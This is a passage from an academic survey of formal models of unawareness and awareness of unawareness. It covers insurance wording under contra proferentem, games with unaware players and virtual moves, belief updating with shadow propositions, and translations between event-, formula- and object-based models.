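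The example works because every real thing has the property in at least one state. If there were a disease that the customer's dog could never catch, the insurer would name that one, and the customer would be right to refuse. Board and Chung call the general form of this problem the Rich-Object Assumption. It holds if, for any wording that does not pay in every state, the insurer can replace the names with those of other real things so that the policy never pays. The customer then gets no insurance in any equilibrium. If the assumption fails, the parties can fully insure some pattern of losses.

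Whether it holds depends on the court's rule, as a second example shows. There are two states and two things, a and b, and the customer has a loss only in w₁. The states in which "a is so and so" and "b is so and so" are true depend on the reading:

| Thing named | First reading | Second reading | Pays under *contra proferentem* | Pays under the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | w₁ | never | w₁ | never |
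| b | w₂ | always | always | w₂ |

Under *contra proferentem*, a policy that names either thing covers the loss, and the insurer names a because it is cheaper. The customer knows this and signs. Under the opposite rule, the insurer would still name a, but the policy would never pay, so a customer who knew this would not sign.

*Contra proferentem* thus changes what people sign by guaranteeing a minimum payout, whatever the unfamiliar words mean. Board and Chung conclude that whenever the rule leaves the customer uninsured because the insurer has too many names to choose from, the opposite rule also leaves the customer uninsured. The same argument applies to any rule that picks one of the two readings for each sentence.

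Board and Chung's proof relies on the fact that a policy never pays more often under the opposite rule than under *contra proferentem*. It does not account for wording so ambiguous that the policy pays in every state under *contra proferentem*. Suppose a policy covers "worn" parts, and there are infinitely many parts. On a loose reading, every part is always worn. On a strict reading, every part is always worn except one hinge, which is worn only in w₁, where the customer has his loss. Under the opposite rule, the insurer names the hinge and the customer is fully insured. Under *contra proferentem*, cover for a worn part pays in every state and so insures nothing, while cover for a part that is *not* worn never pays if the insurer names any part but the hinge. The opposite rule, which favours the drafter, is therefore better in this example. Their conclusion is correct if ambiguity never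 makes a policy pay in every state, which is a mild condition for actual insurance.

The other assumptions are more demanding. The customer has to know how many things he is unaware of, which Board and Chung admit is unrealistic. He also has to know how these things behave in each state, understand the predicates, and expect the insurer to exploit his ignorance as far as she can. But she need not be aware of everything he is aware of, since she cannot write about things she has not thought of.

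The argument requires awareness of unawareness throughout. The customer relies on a version of test sentence 3, that the insurer is aware of things the customer is unaware of, and on beliefs about what those things are like. Without such thoughts, he could not weigh up a policy full of unfamiliar names, and the choice of rule would give him no reason to sign.

### Thinking before signing, and listing rights

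Unlike the insurance model, *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole 2008) lets people become aware of more by making an effort, and this effort is its main subject. A buyer and a seller can contract for a familiar design, which may turn out not to suit the buyer. In that case another design would be better, but neither party is aware of it at the outset. Each can put effort into thinking harder before signing, and a party who discovers the better design can decide whether to mention it. If they sign for the familiar design and it proves unsuitable, they renegotiate.

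Tirole describes his parties as "unaware, but aware that they are unaware", and his account depends on this because someone who was certain that the familiar design was right would have no reason to put more thought into it. But he uses the idea informally. Board and Chung point out that he does not cite the formal literature or say whether his parties satisfy the introspection conditions from the 1998 theorem. In an object-based structure, the designs are objects and the better one exists in only some of the states that the parties consider possible, so they can be unsure whether there is a better design without violating any of these conditions.

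The insurer's customer suspects that the other side has thought of more than he has. In the Bill of Rights game in Chung and Fortnow's *Loopholes* (2016), the legislator who drafts the text is unsure whether he has thought of every right himself. That doubt is the only reason he fears how a judge will read a long list. If he were certain that he had thought of every right, he could list them all and would lose nothing if the judge read the omissions strictly. A legislator who was unaware of some rights but did not suspect it would write his list with the same confidence.

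## Games and learning when a player suspects something unknown

The legislator has to predict how a judge will read his list, and the insurance customer has to predict which diseases the insurer will name. Game theorists usually predict such choices by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only her own. This definition is hard to apply when a player has no conception of some of the moves.

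### Why Nash equilibrium fails

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) starts from a small game between two players, here called Ann and Bob. Ann moves first. If she plays down, the game ends and each gets 1. If she plays across, Bob chooses between down, which gives Ann 2 and Bob 3, and across, which gives Ann 0 and Bob 2. Bob prefers down, so Ann should play across, and these two choices form a Nash equilibrium.

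Now suppose Ann is unaware that Bob can play down. She compares payoffs of 1 and 0 and plays down. In a Nash equilibrium, each player would keep her strategy even if she knew the others' strategies. But Ann cannot know Bob's strategy without conceiving of his move, and once she conceives of it, she sees a different game.

Economists often justify Nash equilibrium by saying that people who play a game repeatedly learn what the others do. In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, Schipper (2021) objects that this justification can fail when a player is unaware of some actions. In his example, a principal can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She is aware of only two of the agent's three possible actions, and delegating is better for her whichever of the two he takes. The third action gives him 10 and her nothing, so he takes it. Both have chosen rationally, but the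 principal has now seen the third action and does the job herself next time, so delegating cannot be the settled result of learning.

Schipper therefore updates what the players are aware of after each round, until rational play reveals nothing new. He proves that every finite game can lead to such a point, and that the game reached there has an equilibrium that further play will not upset. Ann's game is at such a point from the start, because she plays down, Bob never gets to move, and she never finds out what she is unaware of.

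### One game for each point of view

Halpern and Rêgo keep the idea of equilibrium but apply it to a collection of games. One is the complete game as the modeller sees it, and the others are the games that some player, in some situation, believes she is playing. For each decision point in each game, a map F gives the game that the player who moves there believes she is playing, and the points in that game where she thinks she may be.

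When Ann is unaware of Bob's move, two games are enough: the complete game and a smaller one without that move. In the complete game, F maps Ann's decision point to the smaller game and Bob's to the complete game. In the smaller game, both players believe they are playing the smaller game.

F has to meet several conditions. The game a player believes in contains exactly the courses of play she is aware of. Nobody in that game is aware of more than she is, a condition that resembles confinement in unawareness structures. She believes in the same game at every point where she thinks she may be, which resembles stationarity in those structures. Her view of the game changes only when she becomes aware of more.

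A player has a separate strategy for each game she may come to believe in. In a *generalised Nash equilibrium*, each strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, given the game she believes in when she uses it. So Halpern and Rêgo treat Ann before a discovery and Ann after it as two decision makers. This is reasonable because she cannot plan for a discovery she does not foresee, and once she has made it, she cannot change her earlier moves. In the example, Ann plays down, and Bob would play down if he got a turn.

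The collection of games can also represent doubt about someone else's awareness. Suppose Ann is aware of everything but thinks that with probability p Bob has not thought of playing down. The game she believes she is playing starts with a chance move that determines whether he has. Playing across gives her 2 if Bob is aware that he can play down and 0 if he is not, so her expected payoff from it is 2(1 − p), and she plays across if p is below 1/2.

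For every p there is also a generalised Nash equilibrium in which Ann plays down because she expects even an aware Bob to play across. Bob's plan doesn't lower his payoff, since he never gets a turn. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Rêgo and Halpern, 2007) extends sequential equilibrium to these games. Sequential equilibrium requires sensible choices even at points that play does not reach. This rules out Bob's plan, because playing down would give him 3 instead of 2.

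To prove that a generalised Nash equilibrium always exists, Halpern and Rêgo join all the games into one ordinary game. Chance first picks one of the games. Each pair of a player and a game she may believe is being played becomes a separate player, who can earn a payoff only if chance picks her game. The Nash equilibria of the joined game correspond exactly to the generalised Nash equilibria of the collection. There may be infinitely many new players, but each has finitely many decisions and her payoff depends on the choices of finitely many others, which is enough for an equilibrium to exist.

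### Virtual moves

So far, an unaware Ann has no suspicions, because the game she believes in contains only moves she is aware of. Halpern and Rêgo give two reasons for modelling suspicion. A country at war may make peace overtures because it believes its enemy has some new technology, even if it can't imagine what the technology is. Somebody may also put off a decision because she thinks she may learn of further options.

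They represent such a suspicion by adding a *virtual move* to the game Ann believes she is playing. The move stands for something else Bob can do at this point, and the payoffs after it are Ann's guesses. She may be wrong, so the complete game need not contain a corresponding move, and if it does, the real consequences may be very different from her guesses. Ann can also add virtual moves of her own, which is how someone who delays a decision would see her situation.

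In Ann's game, we can give Bob a virtual move that Ann thinks would give him 3. She then expects him to use it, and her choice depends on what she thinks it would give her:

| What Ann thinks Bob can do | Value of across to Ann | Ann plays | Ann actually gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play across | 0 | down | 1 |
| Play across, or do something that gives her 1.5 | 1.5 | across | 2 |
| Play across, or do something that gives her 0.5 | 0.5 | down | 1 |

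In the second row, Bob plays down, as he would in any case, and Ann gets 2. She was right to suspect something, though she had the number wrong.

Ann may also be unsure whether Bob has another move, as in the second test sentence. A chance move at the start of her game can determine this too. If she thinks with probability r that he has a move that would give her 1.5, playing across is worth 1.5r to her, and she plays across if r is above 2/3.

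Suspicion can also make a player more cautious. Suppose that attacking is worth 2 to a general if the enemy has no unknown weapon and −3 if it has one, while peace talks are worth 1. She attacks if she suspects nothing, but prefers to talk once she gives the weapon a probability above 1/5.

The proof that a generalised Nash equilibrium exists still works with virtual moves, but the equilibrium only ensures that Ann responds well to her guess, and any guess is allowed. Halpern and Rêgo compare virtual moves to the way chess programs explore a game to a certain depth and then assign a value to the position. In chess, such values can draw on experience with similar positions, whereas the general has little to base a value on. Schipper also takes the payoffs after imaginary moves as given.

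A player who suspects something unknown may discover it through play. If Ann plays across, she sees Bob's move, and from then on both players are aware of the whole game and keep playing across and down. If she guesses that the unknown move would give her 0.5, she never plays across and can go on suspecting the move indefinitely. Schipper makes the same point about steady states in general, where a player remains aware of her unawareness only if she decides not to investigate it.

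### Event-based games

Meier and Schipper (2014) build games on unawareness structures. In an ordinary Bayesian game, players assign probabilities to whatever they are uncertain about, such as each other's payoffs. In a *Bayesian game with unawareness*, the actions available to a player depend on the state, and she assigns probabilities to the states of only one space, which may be less expressive than the space containing the actual state.

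Every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium, and we can construct one by working up from the bottom of the lattice. Players who reason in a poor space never consider richer states possible, so their equilibrium choices remain optimal when we add more aware players.

Meier and Schipper also show that a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game survives slight doubts about whether the others are aware of all their actions exactly when nobody in it uses a weakly dominated strategy. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Ann and Bob's original game has a Nash equilibrium in which Ann plays down because Bob plans to play across. Bob's plan is weakly dominated by a plan to play down. If there is any chance that Ann has not thought of her own option to play down, she may play across, and Bob then does better by playing down.

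Like the unawareness structures they are built on, these games can represent Bob's doubts about Ann's awareness but not Ann's suspicion about Bob. Giving Bob a placeholder action called "something" in the poorer states would not solve this. In Meier and Schipper's definition, the states where an action is available form an event, and an event contains all richer versions of its states. Bob would therefore still have "something" in the richest space, as an additional action next to the real one rather than a stand-in for it.

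Later work adds suspicion to game trees. Schipper notes that the tree-based games he published with Heifetz and Meier in 2013 allow imaginary moves as placeholders, and he sketches how discovery would work in them. In his example, two players always receive equal payoffs. The first player can stop, which gives each 4, or continue. If he continues, option R gives each 3 as far as he can see, and his other options give each 5 or 0, depending on what his partner does. He would therefore never continue in order to choose R, but only R can lead to a further move by his partner that he is unaware of.

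If the player suspects that his partner may then do "something" or "another thing" and rates these possibilities highly enough, continuing and choosing R is his only reasonable plan. He then discovers the real move, and R is still his best choice. Both imaginary moves correspond to the same real move in the richer tree, but the definition of Bayesian games with unawareness does not allow such a correspondence. Schipper leaves the full theory to future research.

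Other event-based work has not filled the gap. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) includes a column player who is unaware of an extra move of the row player and unaware of this unawareness, so, like Ann at first, she suspects nothing. Schipper's quantified events could in principle express a player's suspicion, but he only announces an application to games in his draft.

### Reasons to suspect something

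Virtual moves represent a suspicion but don't explain why anyone should have it. Grant and Quiggin's inductive argument, discussed earlier in connection with speculative trade, gives reasons. In their games too, each player sees a restricted version of the real game, with some courses of play missing. She always believes she is aware of everything, even if she remembers being wrong about this before.

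Grant and Quiggin therefore introduce a weaker attitude, which they call support by induction, in two forms:

- History supports a claim if the player believes that it was true at some earlier point and does not believe that it was ever false.
- Observation of others supports a claim about herself if she believes the same claim about every other player.

They argue that if a player has become aware of something new during the game, her past experience supports the claim that there is something she is unaware of. In a two-player game, observation supports the same claim whenever a player thinks the other is unaware of something.

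The definition of historical support is too strict for this argument. Suppose that Ann discovered something at her second move, nothing at her third, and is now at her fourth. By Grant and Quiggin's result, she believes that she was aware of everything at her third move. She therefore believes that the claim has been false at least once, so it no longer has historical support. Grant and Quiggin mention such uneventful periods, but their definition does not allow for them. Counting how often she has discovered something would serve their purpose better.

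The argument from other people has a different weakness, because it also applies to a player who really is aware of everything. If she sees that her opponent has overlooked a move, she will wrongly conclude that she has probably overlooked one too. Grant and Quiggin accept that she may sometimes have reason to think she is the better judge of the problem at hand.

Inductive support also cannot affect her choice through probabilities, since the game she sees contains no course of play with an unknown event in it. Grant and Quiggin let it affect her choice through rules that exclude actions, such as a rule against any action that may have unforeseen bad consequences. They call a rule "ecologically rational" for a player if, in the complete game, she does at least as well with it as without it. The rule against unforeseen bad consequences stops the owner and the buyer of the firm from trading,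 but it does not help Ann, who loses by being too cautious. Grant and Quiggin recognise that surprises can be welcome and discuss the funding of basic research, where nobody can say in advance what the investigators will find.

Induction can also justify ignoring the unknown. If a player has so far noticed every relevant possibility at least a few moves before it mattered, she can treat herself as aware of everything relevant to her decision once the rest of the game is simple enough. Without such a rule, her general suspicion that she is unaware of something could prevent her from acting.

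### Shadow propositions

Once someone discovers what she suspected, her beliefs have to change. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) adds probabilities to Halpern and Rêgo's revised logic and distinguishes two kinds of primitive proposition. Real propositions are ordinary statements, while *shadow propositions* stand for whatever an agent suspects but cannot yet put into words, much like the labels in the earlier logic. Each state an agent considers possible has a vocabulary made up of the real propositions she is aware of and possibly some shadow propositions.

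The drawback is that she does not consider the actual state possible if it contains a real proposition she is unaware of. The model therefore describes beliefs, which can be false, whereas the earlier logic could describe knowledge.

When the agent becomes aware of a new proposition, she updates in three steps:

1. She discards every state that has no shadow proposition for the new one to replace.
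2. In each remaining state, she replaces a shadow proposition with the new one, which takes over its truth value. If there are several candidates, she may split the state into several versions, one for each interpretation.
3. She rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The versions of a split state share its probability.

Halpern and Piermont motivate the rule with an agent who sees somebody act strangely and, believing himself aware of everything relevant, concludes that the other person is irrational. We can put numbers on a similar case, in which Ann offers Bob what looks like a good deal and he refuses. She is not sure whether he has a good reason and considers four states possible. She then hears of a tax that might apply to the deal.

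| Shadow propositions | Bob has a good reason | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 0.6 | 0 |
| one | yes | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| one | no | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| two | yes | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Ann rules out the first state, because in it there is nothing she has not thought of. The remaining states had a total probability of 0.4, so she divides each of their probabilities by 0.4. The probability that Bob has a good reason rises from 0.3 to 0.75, although Ann has not learned whether the tax applies. If she learned that it does, she would update again in the ordinary way.

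This differs from "reverse Bayesianism", which Karni and Vierø proposed in 2013. The principle requires the relative probabilities of things one was already aware of to stay the same when awareness grows. Ann was already aware of both "Bob has a good reason" and its negation, so the odds would have to remain 3 to 7. That seems wrong for somebody who suspected that she was missing something, because the discovery confirms her suspicion.

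In the last state of the table, the tax could be either of the two shadow propositions. If one is true there and the other false, Ann must divide the probability of 0.25 between a version in which the tax applies and a version in which it does not. Her earlier beliefs do not determine how to divide it, because she could not ask which of the two stood for a tax she had never heard of. The rule also does not cover a discovery she had given probability 0.

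Ann's suspicion that there is something *else* falls from 0.4 to 0.25, because in two of the three remaining states the tax was the only thing missing. Grant and Quiggin treat a surprise as a reason to expect more surprises, but whether it should make Ann more suspicious depends on whether she already thought that unknown things come in groups. If she had given probability 0.6 to no shadow proposition, 0.1 to one and 0.3 to two, the tax would have raised her suspicion from 0.4 to 0.75.

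With several agents, updating the model after one agent's discovery makes it much larger. Halpern and Piermont assume that the others do not notice the discovery, so the new model has to include their outdated beliefs about the agent who made it, and that agent's correct beliefs about those outdated beliefs. In their example with two agents, the model grows from three states to eight.

One application of the rule is to restaurants that can post a hygiene rating. If customers know the rating system, the best restaurants post their ratings, the next best follow so that nobody assumes they are worse than they are, and so on down to the worst. Customers who have never heard of ratings draw no conclusion when a restaurant doesn't post one.

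Suppose restaurants come in three levels of quality, worth 1, 2 and 3 to a customer who gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Without a rating, he will pay up to 7/4. If a middling restaurant posts its rating and he interprets it correctly, he will pay up to 2. But he may think there are only two grades and that the worst restaurants get this one too. He then gives probability 2/3 to the lowest quality and 1/3 to the middle one, and will pay only up to 4/3.

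The restaurant's decision therefore depends on how it expects the customer to interpret something new to him. Suppose it has to set a single price and he infers nothing from it. Without the rating, it can sell for 7/4. With the rating, it can charge 4/3 and always sell, or charge 2 and sell only if he interprets the rating correctly. It should post the rating only if it thinks he will interpret it correctly with probability above 7/8.

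## What depends on choosing events, formulas or objects

The preceding frameworks represent an unknown thing by an event, a formula or an object. This choice makes little difference to what a model can express if the model lacks the quantifier "there is", as several authors have proved by translating models of one kind into models of another. The choice matters more in models that include the quantifier.

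### Translations without "there is"

Board and colleagues reduce each model to its events and the operators on them, namely negation, conjunction, and each agent's knowledge and awareness. A model M *embeds* in a model N if we can match every event of M with its own event of N so that these operators are preserved. For example, if E matches F, then "agent 1 knows E" must match "agent 1 knows F".

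To embed an unawareness structure in an object-based structure, they proceed in four steps:

1. Keep only the states of the richest space.
2. Treat the basic propositions that make up the vocabularies as objects.
3. Let an agent consider possible every remaining state that projects to a state she considered possible before.
4. Match each event with a pair (R, S), where R contains the remaining states in which the event holds and S is the event's vocabulary.

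In the opposite direction, the construction copies the whole set of states once for every set of objects. Each copy is the space whose vocabulary is that set, and the projections map each state to its own copies. The states an agent considers possible lie in the copy for the objects in the vocabulary that she is aware of.

In the example of the practitioner and the drug, the smallest unawareness structure had two upper states, q and ¬q, one blank state below them, and six events. The object-based version has the states q and ¬q and one object, the drug, which gives eight pairs (R, S). Six of them match the old events. The other two, ({q}, ∅) and ({¬q}, ∅), mention no object and mean "something would help" and "nothing would help". Translating back gives a larger unawareness structure with two spaces of two states each and all eight events. Its two lower states differ even though their space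 has no vocabulary.

An unawareness structure can contain the events that general thoughts require if its poor spaces have enough states. But it has no rule that identifies one of those events as "there is something that would help", because an embedding preserves only negation, conjunction, knowledge and awareness.

If neither kind of model requires knowledge to be true and introspective, each kind embeds in the other. With these requirements, every unawareness structure still embeds in an object-based model, but the converse also requires each agent to be aware of the same objects in every state she considers possible. Suppose an agent is aware of a and b in state w₁ but only of a in w₂, and in either state considers both possible. Then in w₁ she is aware of b without knowing that she is. This cannot happen in an unawareness structure, where anyone who is aware of an event knows that she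 is.

Board and colleagues left open whether every unawareness structure embeds in an object-based one that meets this further condition. A small example shows that the answer is no. The lower space has two states, which describe only whether a patient has a rash. The upper space has three:

- In N there is no rash, and the practitioner is aware of a certain drug.
- In R₁ there is a rash, and he is aware of the drug.
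- In R₂ there is a rash, and he is unaware of the drug.

In N and R₁ he considers N and R₁ possible. In R₂ and in the lower states, he considers both lower states possible. This meets all five conditions on possibility correspondences, and he never knows whether there is a rash. But he is unaware of the drug only when there is a rash. Under the further condition, he would implicitly know in R₂ that he is unaware of the drug, and hence that there is a rash. Since he is aware of rashes, he would then explicitly know that there is one, which contradicts his never knowing whether there is a rash.

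Halpern and Rêgo, in *Interactive Unawareness Revisited* (2008), compare unawareness structures with lists of formulas that meet the two usual conditions. To turn a model with lists into an unawareness structure, they too make a copy of the set of states for every vocabulary. In the other direction, they keep the states of all spaces and fill in the truth values that the poorer states lack. Every formula that had a truth value in a state keeps it, if we read knowledge in unawareness structures as explicit knowledge. The rash example can be translated this way, because the lower state without a rash becomes a full state in which the practitioner is unaware of the drug. The translation preserves what is true in each state, but the practitioner is no longer unaware of the drug only when there is a rash.

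In an unawareness structure, a formula can be true, false or undefined. Hardly any formula is true in every state, because the poorest states leave almost everything undefined. If we instead call a formula valid when it is never false, the two kinds of model have the same valid formulas and hence the same axioms. Halpern and Rêgo also axiomatise the formulas that are true in every state, which requires an additional kind of "if … then". Adding to these axioms that no formula is undefined gives the ordinary logic of knowledge for several agents.

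The revised logic of Halpern and Rêgo, in which each state has its own language, is even closer to unawareness structures. Without quantifiers, and with knowledge as the only operator, it has exactly the same axioms. Knowledge in this logic already requires the relevant vocabulary, so it behaves like explicit knowledge even without a list of the formulas each agent is aware of.

Unawareness structures originally had no implicit knowledge. Belardinelli and Schipper add a second possibility correspondence for each agent, which stays within the space of the actual state. Projecting the states it allows into the space of the agent's awareness gives the states the agent explicitly considers possible. With this addition, unawareness structures and models with lists make the same formulas true, including formulas about implicit knowledge. We obtain the model with lists by keeping only the richest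 space.

Explicit knowledge does not determine this second correspondence. Suppose an agent knows whether p is true and is unaware of q. She may or may not implicitly know whether q is true, and her explicit knowledge is the same in either case. In the rash example, no second correspondence meets Belardinelli and Schipper's conditions, for the same reason that the embedding fails.

In a footnote to *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, Wesley Holliday explains why the translations work. An event in an unawareness structure amounts to a vocabulary paired with the set of states in the richest space at which the event holds. Board and Chung's events are pairs of the same sort. When awareness depends only on primitive propositions, all that matters about a formula is likewise where it is true and which propositions it mentions.

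### Why the translations stop at "there is"

None of these theorems covers quantified statements. In his 2022 draft, Schipper lists the precise relation between his structures and those of Halpern and Rêgo, Board and Chung, and Sillari as a question for further research. Board and colleagues restrict their comparison to the case where every object exists in every state.

The Bill of Rights example shows what this restriction leaves out. In a simplified version, the only object is the freedom to choose one's own fate, which is a real right in state t but not in state s. The legislator is unaware of it and considers both states possible. The translation gives two spaces with two states each, and at every state he considers both states of the lower space possible. The result is Schipper's example of doubt about whether there is anything more, with t in place of q and s in place of ¬q. In both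 models, "there is something I am unaware of" is true in t and false in s, and the legislator does not know whether it is true.

The models differ on why it is false in s. In Board and Chung's model, he is missing nothing in s, because the right does not exist there. In the translated structure, "the freedom to choose one's own fate is a real right" is an event that the richest space can express in both s and t, and he is unaware of it in both. The same conflict arose in the section on quantified events, where the practitioner was aware of everything and yet unaware of the drug. Board and Chung avoid it by distinguishing what we can describe in a state from what exists there, and Halpern and Rêgo avoid it by giving s a smaller language.

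### Statements that are true in the same states

Someone may understand every word of "2,021 is a prime number" and still not know whether it is true. Since 2,021 is 43 times 47, the sentence is false in every state, so in an unawareness structure everyone who is aware of its vocabulary knows that it is false. Fagin and Halpern's lists can represent a person who has not worked this out. If being aware of a formula means being able to decide it within ten seconds, "21 is a prime number" may be on her list but "2,021 is a prime number" may not.

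Lists lose this ability when they depend only on primitive propositions, and the translations above assume that they do. A modeller therefore cannot have both the fine distinctions and the equivalence with events.

Belardinelli and Schipper defend the coarser option. Economists want to know how unawareness by itself affects behaviour, so they assume that people make no mistakes about the things they are aware of. Real patients and investors, however, are unaware of some things and slow to reason about others, so anyone who uses a model without computational limits will attribute all their errors to unawareness. The coarser option is enough for the referral, because the practitioner would not find the missing drug by thinking longer about what he already knows.

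Board and Chung's pairs distinguish statements that mention different objects, but they can represent the person who has not factorised 2,021 only if we assume she has never heard of the number.

We can also add sentences to a model of events. Holliday suggests that an agent is aware of a sentence if she is aware of the event that each of its parts expresses. She can then be aware of "it rains or it does not" but not of "the drug helps or it does not", although both express the event that contains all states. Under this rule, however, she cannot be aware of only one of two simple sentences that are true in the same states, as "the glass contains water" and "the glass contains H₂O" may be. Holliday notes that we could avoid this by recording awareness of simple sentences directly, as Fagin and Halpern do.

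### What "every x" ranges over

Halpern and Rêgo had to restrict x to formulas without quantifiers to avoid a circularity. Schipper doesn't need this restriction because the set of events is fixed before we evaluate any quantified statement. "For every x, x" then means only that all the events in the domain occur together, which never happens because the domain contains contradictions. The variable can even stand for quantified events. For example, the x in "I am aware of every x" ranges over that event too.

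This is an advantage over formulas but not over objects, which raise no circularity either.

Events are less convenient for counting what someone is unaware of. In the small structure with one drug, the practitioner is unaware of four events: that the drug would help, that it would not, that it either would or would not, and that it both would and would not. In the structure with two drugs and four spaces, he is unaware of 24 of the 26 events. "I am unaware of exactly two things" would therefore need a more complicated meaning than that two values of x satisfy a condition. This matters when behaviour depends on the number of things an agent is unaware of, as with the insurance customer who knows there are two things he is unaware of.

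### Saying what kind of thing is missing

Objects make it easy to express what the practitioner wants from the oncologist, a treatment that would help and that he has not heard of. Quantified events can express this too. In Schipper's model, we can define an event operator H such that H(x) is x itself if x is an event of the form "such and such a treatment would help this patient", and the contradiction in the vocabulary of x otherwise. The practitioner's thought is then "There might exist an x such that I am unaware of x, and H(x)". But to define H, we need a list of the events that count, with one entry for each treatment, and this list is in effect a stock of objects.

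Objects need not be things in the ordinary sense. In the embedding they are propositions, and Board and colleagues conclude that this is a valid way to read an object-based structure. They still see some benefit in distinguishing objects from their properties.

A modeller who uses objects must also decide what counts as one object. A drug and a slightly altered version of it could be one treatment or two, and the practitioner has no opinion about this because he has heard of neither. A modeller who uses formulas or events makes a similar but less visible decision when choosing the primitive propositions or the spaces. If the agent's choices depend on this decision, he needs beliefs about how things he has never thought of are divided up, and it is hard to see where he would get them. This is a good reason not to rely on predictions that change when we split one object into two.

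### What choices can reveal

The models with lists or objects start from implicit knowledge, whereas unawareness structures start from explicit knowledge. Schipper prefers to start from explicit knowledge because people can base their choices only on what they explicitly know, so an experimenter can test for explicit but not implicit knowledge.

An agent who knows whether p is true but is unaware of q will make the same choice between any two bets she can understand, whether or not she implicitly knows q. Holliday gives two versions of Watson on the silent night. Watson explicitly knows the same things in both, but in one of them he would know that no dog had barked if he were aware of the possibility. This suggests testing which version holds by mentioning dogs to him and seeing what he concludes.

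The test does not isolate implicit knowledge. As Schipper points out, a person who becomes aware of something is in a new state of mind and may also know different things. In the example of Halpern and Piermont's updating rule, Ann changed her view of Bob's reasons merely because she heard of a tax. Watson may likewise learn something from the mention of dogs.

The objection has less force for awareness of unawareness. In the models of Halpern and Rêgo and of Board and Chung, every agent is aware of "there is something I am unaware of", so whatever she implicitly knows about it, she also knows explicitly. She can act on this knowledge, as Karni and Vierø's patient does when she stays with the established medication. An agent's choices fail to reveal her implicit knowledge only where it concerns particular things she has not conceived of.

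Awareness of an event is hard to test by asking. Holliday assumes that an agent is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of some sentence that she understands and that expresses it. An experimenter who asked her about sentences expressing the event could show that she is aware of it by finding one that she is aware of and understands. But no number of failures would show that she is unaware of the event, because there may always be another sentence to try. Asking can also make her aware of the event.

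### Probabilities and games

Economists also need probabilities for most applications. They usually use type spaces, in which a player's type specifies the probabilities she assigns to the facts and to the other players' types. Schipper wants to model awareness of unawareness with events alone because such a model is closer to Aumann's model and to type spaces, and because applied researchers would not have to learn a quantified logic. Belardinelli and Schipper add that game theorists and decision theorists rarely describe a situation in a formal language.

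This argument applies to lists of formulas but hardly to objects. Board and Chung's set-theoretic version contains no formulas, and they have already used it with probabilities to study insurance and speculative trade.

Quantifying over events raises two problems when there are uncountably many of them. First, "for every x" joins all the events in the domain by "and", and we can be certain of each event without being certain that they all hold. Suppose someone picks a point between 0 and 1 at random. For each number r, we are certain that the point is not r, but we are also certain that it is some number. Second, "every x is so and so" may not have a probability at all. Schipper lists both as problems to solve before he can build type spaces with quantified events. Formulas have an advantage here, because Halpern and Rêgo use a countable set of primitive propositions, so x ranges over countably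 many formulas. Neither problem arises in finite models.

### Event-based models that disagree

Two event-based models can differ from each other as much as either differs from a model with formulas. In an unawareness structure, events do not obey all the usual laws for "and" and "or". Under those laws, "it rains, and it rains or the drug works" is the same event as "it rains", but in an unawareness structure the first has a truth value only in states that can describe the drug. Holliday keeps all the usual laws and represents unawareness differently.

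In his model, some states are only partial descriptions, and others refine them. The model of the story in which Watson notices a dog only if it barks has three states: m, which settles nothing, and its refinements b (the dog barks) and s (it is silent). An event contains every refinement of its states. It also contains a partial state if every refinement of that state has a further refinement in the event, where each state counts as a refinement of itself. So the event "the dog barks or it does not" contains m as well as b and s, which makes it equal to Ω, the set of all states. In an unawareness structure, the corresponding event would leave out the blank state.

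Awareness has its own correspondence, which gives for each state the possibilities the agent can conceive of there. She is aware of an event E if, starting from any possibility she can conceive of, she can also conceive of the least specific refinements in which E holds and the least specific ones in which it fails. In b, Watson can conceive of all three possibilities. In s he can conceive only of m, so he cannot draw the distinction between barking and silence and is unaware of the barking.

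Knowledge does not determine awareness in this model. Suppose two agents know only Ω in every state, but one can conceive of all three possibilities and the other only of m. The first is uncertain whether the dog barks, while the second has no conception of it. In the model of Heifetz and colleagues, such agents differ in what they know, because only the uncertain agent knows the tautology "the dog barks or it does not", which is a different event from Ω in that model.

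Holliday also answers the 1998 theorem differently. In s, Watson is unaware of the barking and can never know that he is unaware of it. The event that he does not know of his unawareness is therefore Ω, which he knows. Plausibility would then make him aware of his own unawareness. Holliday replies that Watson can know Ω without thinking of it under that description, and for events that nobody could know, he drops the part of plausibility that this argument uses. Unawareness structures keep plausibility in full.

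The same reasoning weakens the assumption that whoever is aware of "p and q" is aware of q, which seemed hard to give up in the first section. The example of rain with wind supports it only for sentences. In game theory, every Nash equilibrium is also a *correlated equilibrium*, a more general concept that many people have not heard of. So the event that Ann and Bob play a Nash equilibrium is the same set of states as the event that they play a Nash equilibrium and a correlated equilibrium. People can be aware of this event without having the concept of correlated equilibrium. Fritz and Lederman were therefore right to reject the assumption for plain sets of states, but it remains plausible in an unawareness structure, because events there have a vocabulary.

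Holliday's main argument against defining awareness in terms of knowledge concerns an overconfident investor. He believes that a firm is profitable and that he knows this, but the firm is unprofitable and hides it by fraud. He therefore does not know that it is profitable, and he does not know that he does not know. If awareness means knowing something or knowing that one does not know it, he is unaware of the firm's profitability, although he thinks about it all the time. That definition therefore fails when people have false beliefs. The argument does not affect the other definition in unawareness structures, by which someone is aware of an event if every state he considers possible can express it. Board and colleagues use this other definition for their generalised structures for the same reason.

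The difference also affects the test sentences. Holliday only sketches how to add quantifiers, but in a finite model "there is an event I am unaware of" can again be the union of the particular events. Suppose a patient has gout, lupus or scurvy, knows which, and has heard only of the illness he has. With gout, he can distinguish only between having gout and not having it. The event that he is unaware of lupus is the event that he does not have lupus, and he is unaware of this event whenever it occurs. KU introspection and AU introspection therefore hold. But he is unaware of something in every state, so the union is Ω, and he knows that there is an event he is unaware of.

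Sentence 1 is then trivially true, because the union is Ω, and he would know Ω whatever the union stood for. We can make the sentence nontrivial by adding a fourth state, in which the patient is healthy and has heard of all three illnesses, and supposing that he can always tell whether he is healthy. The union now contains only the three states with an illness, and he knows the union in each of them. Holliday proves that any operators satisfying a few basic axioms come from a model of his kind, and the operators in this example satisfy those axioms. In an unawareness structure, by contrast, nobody can know the corresponding event W₁.

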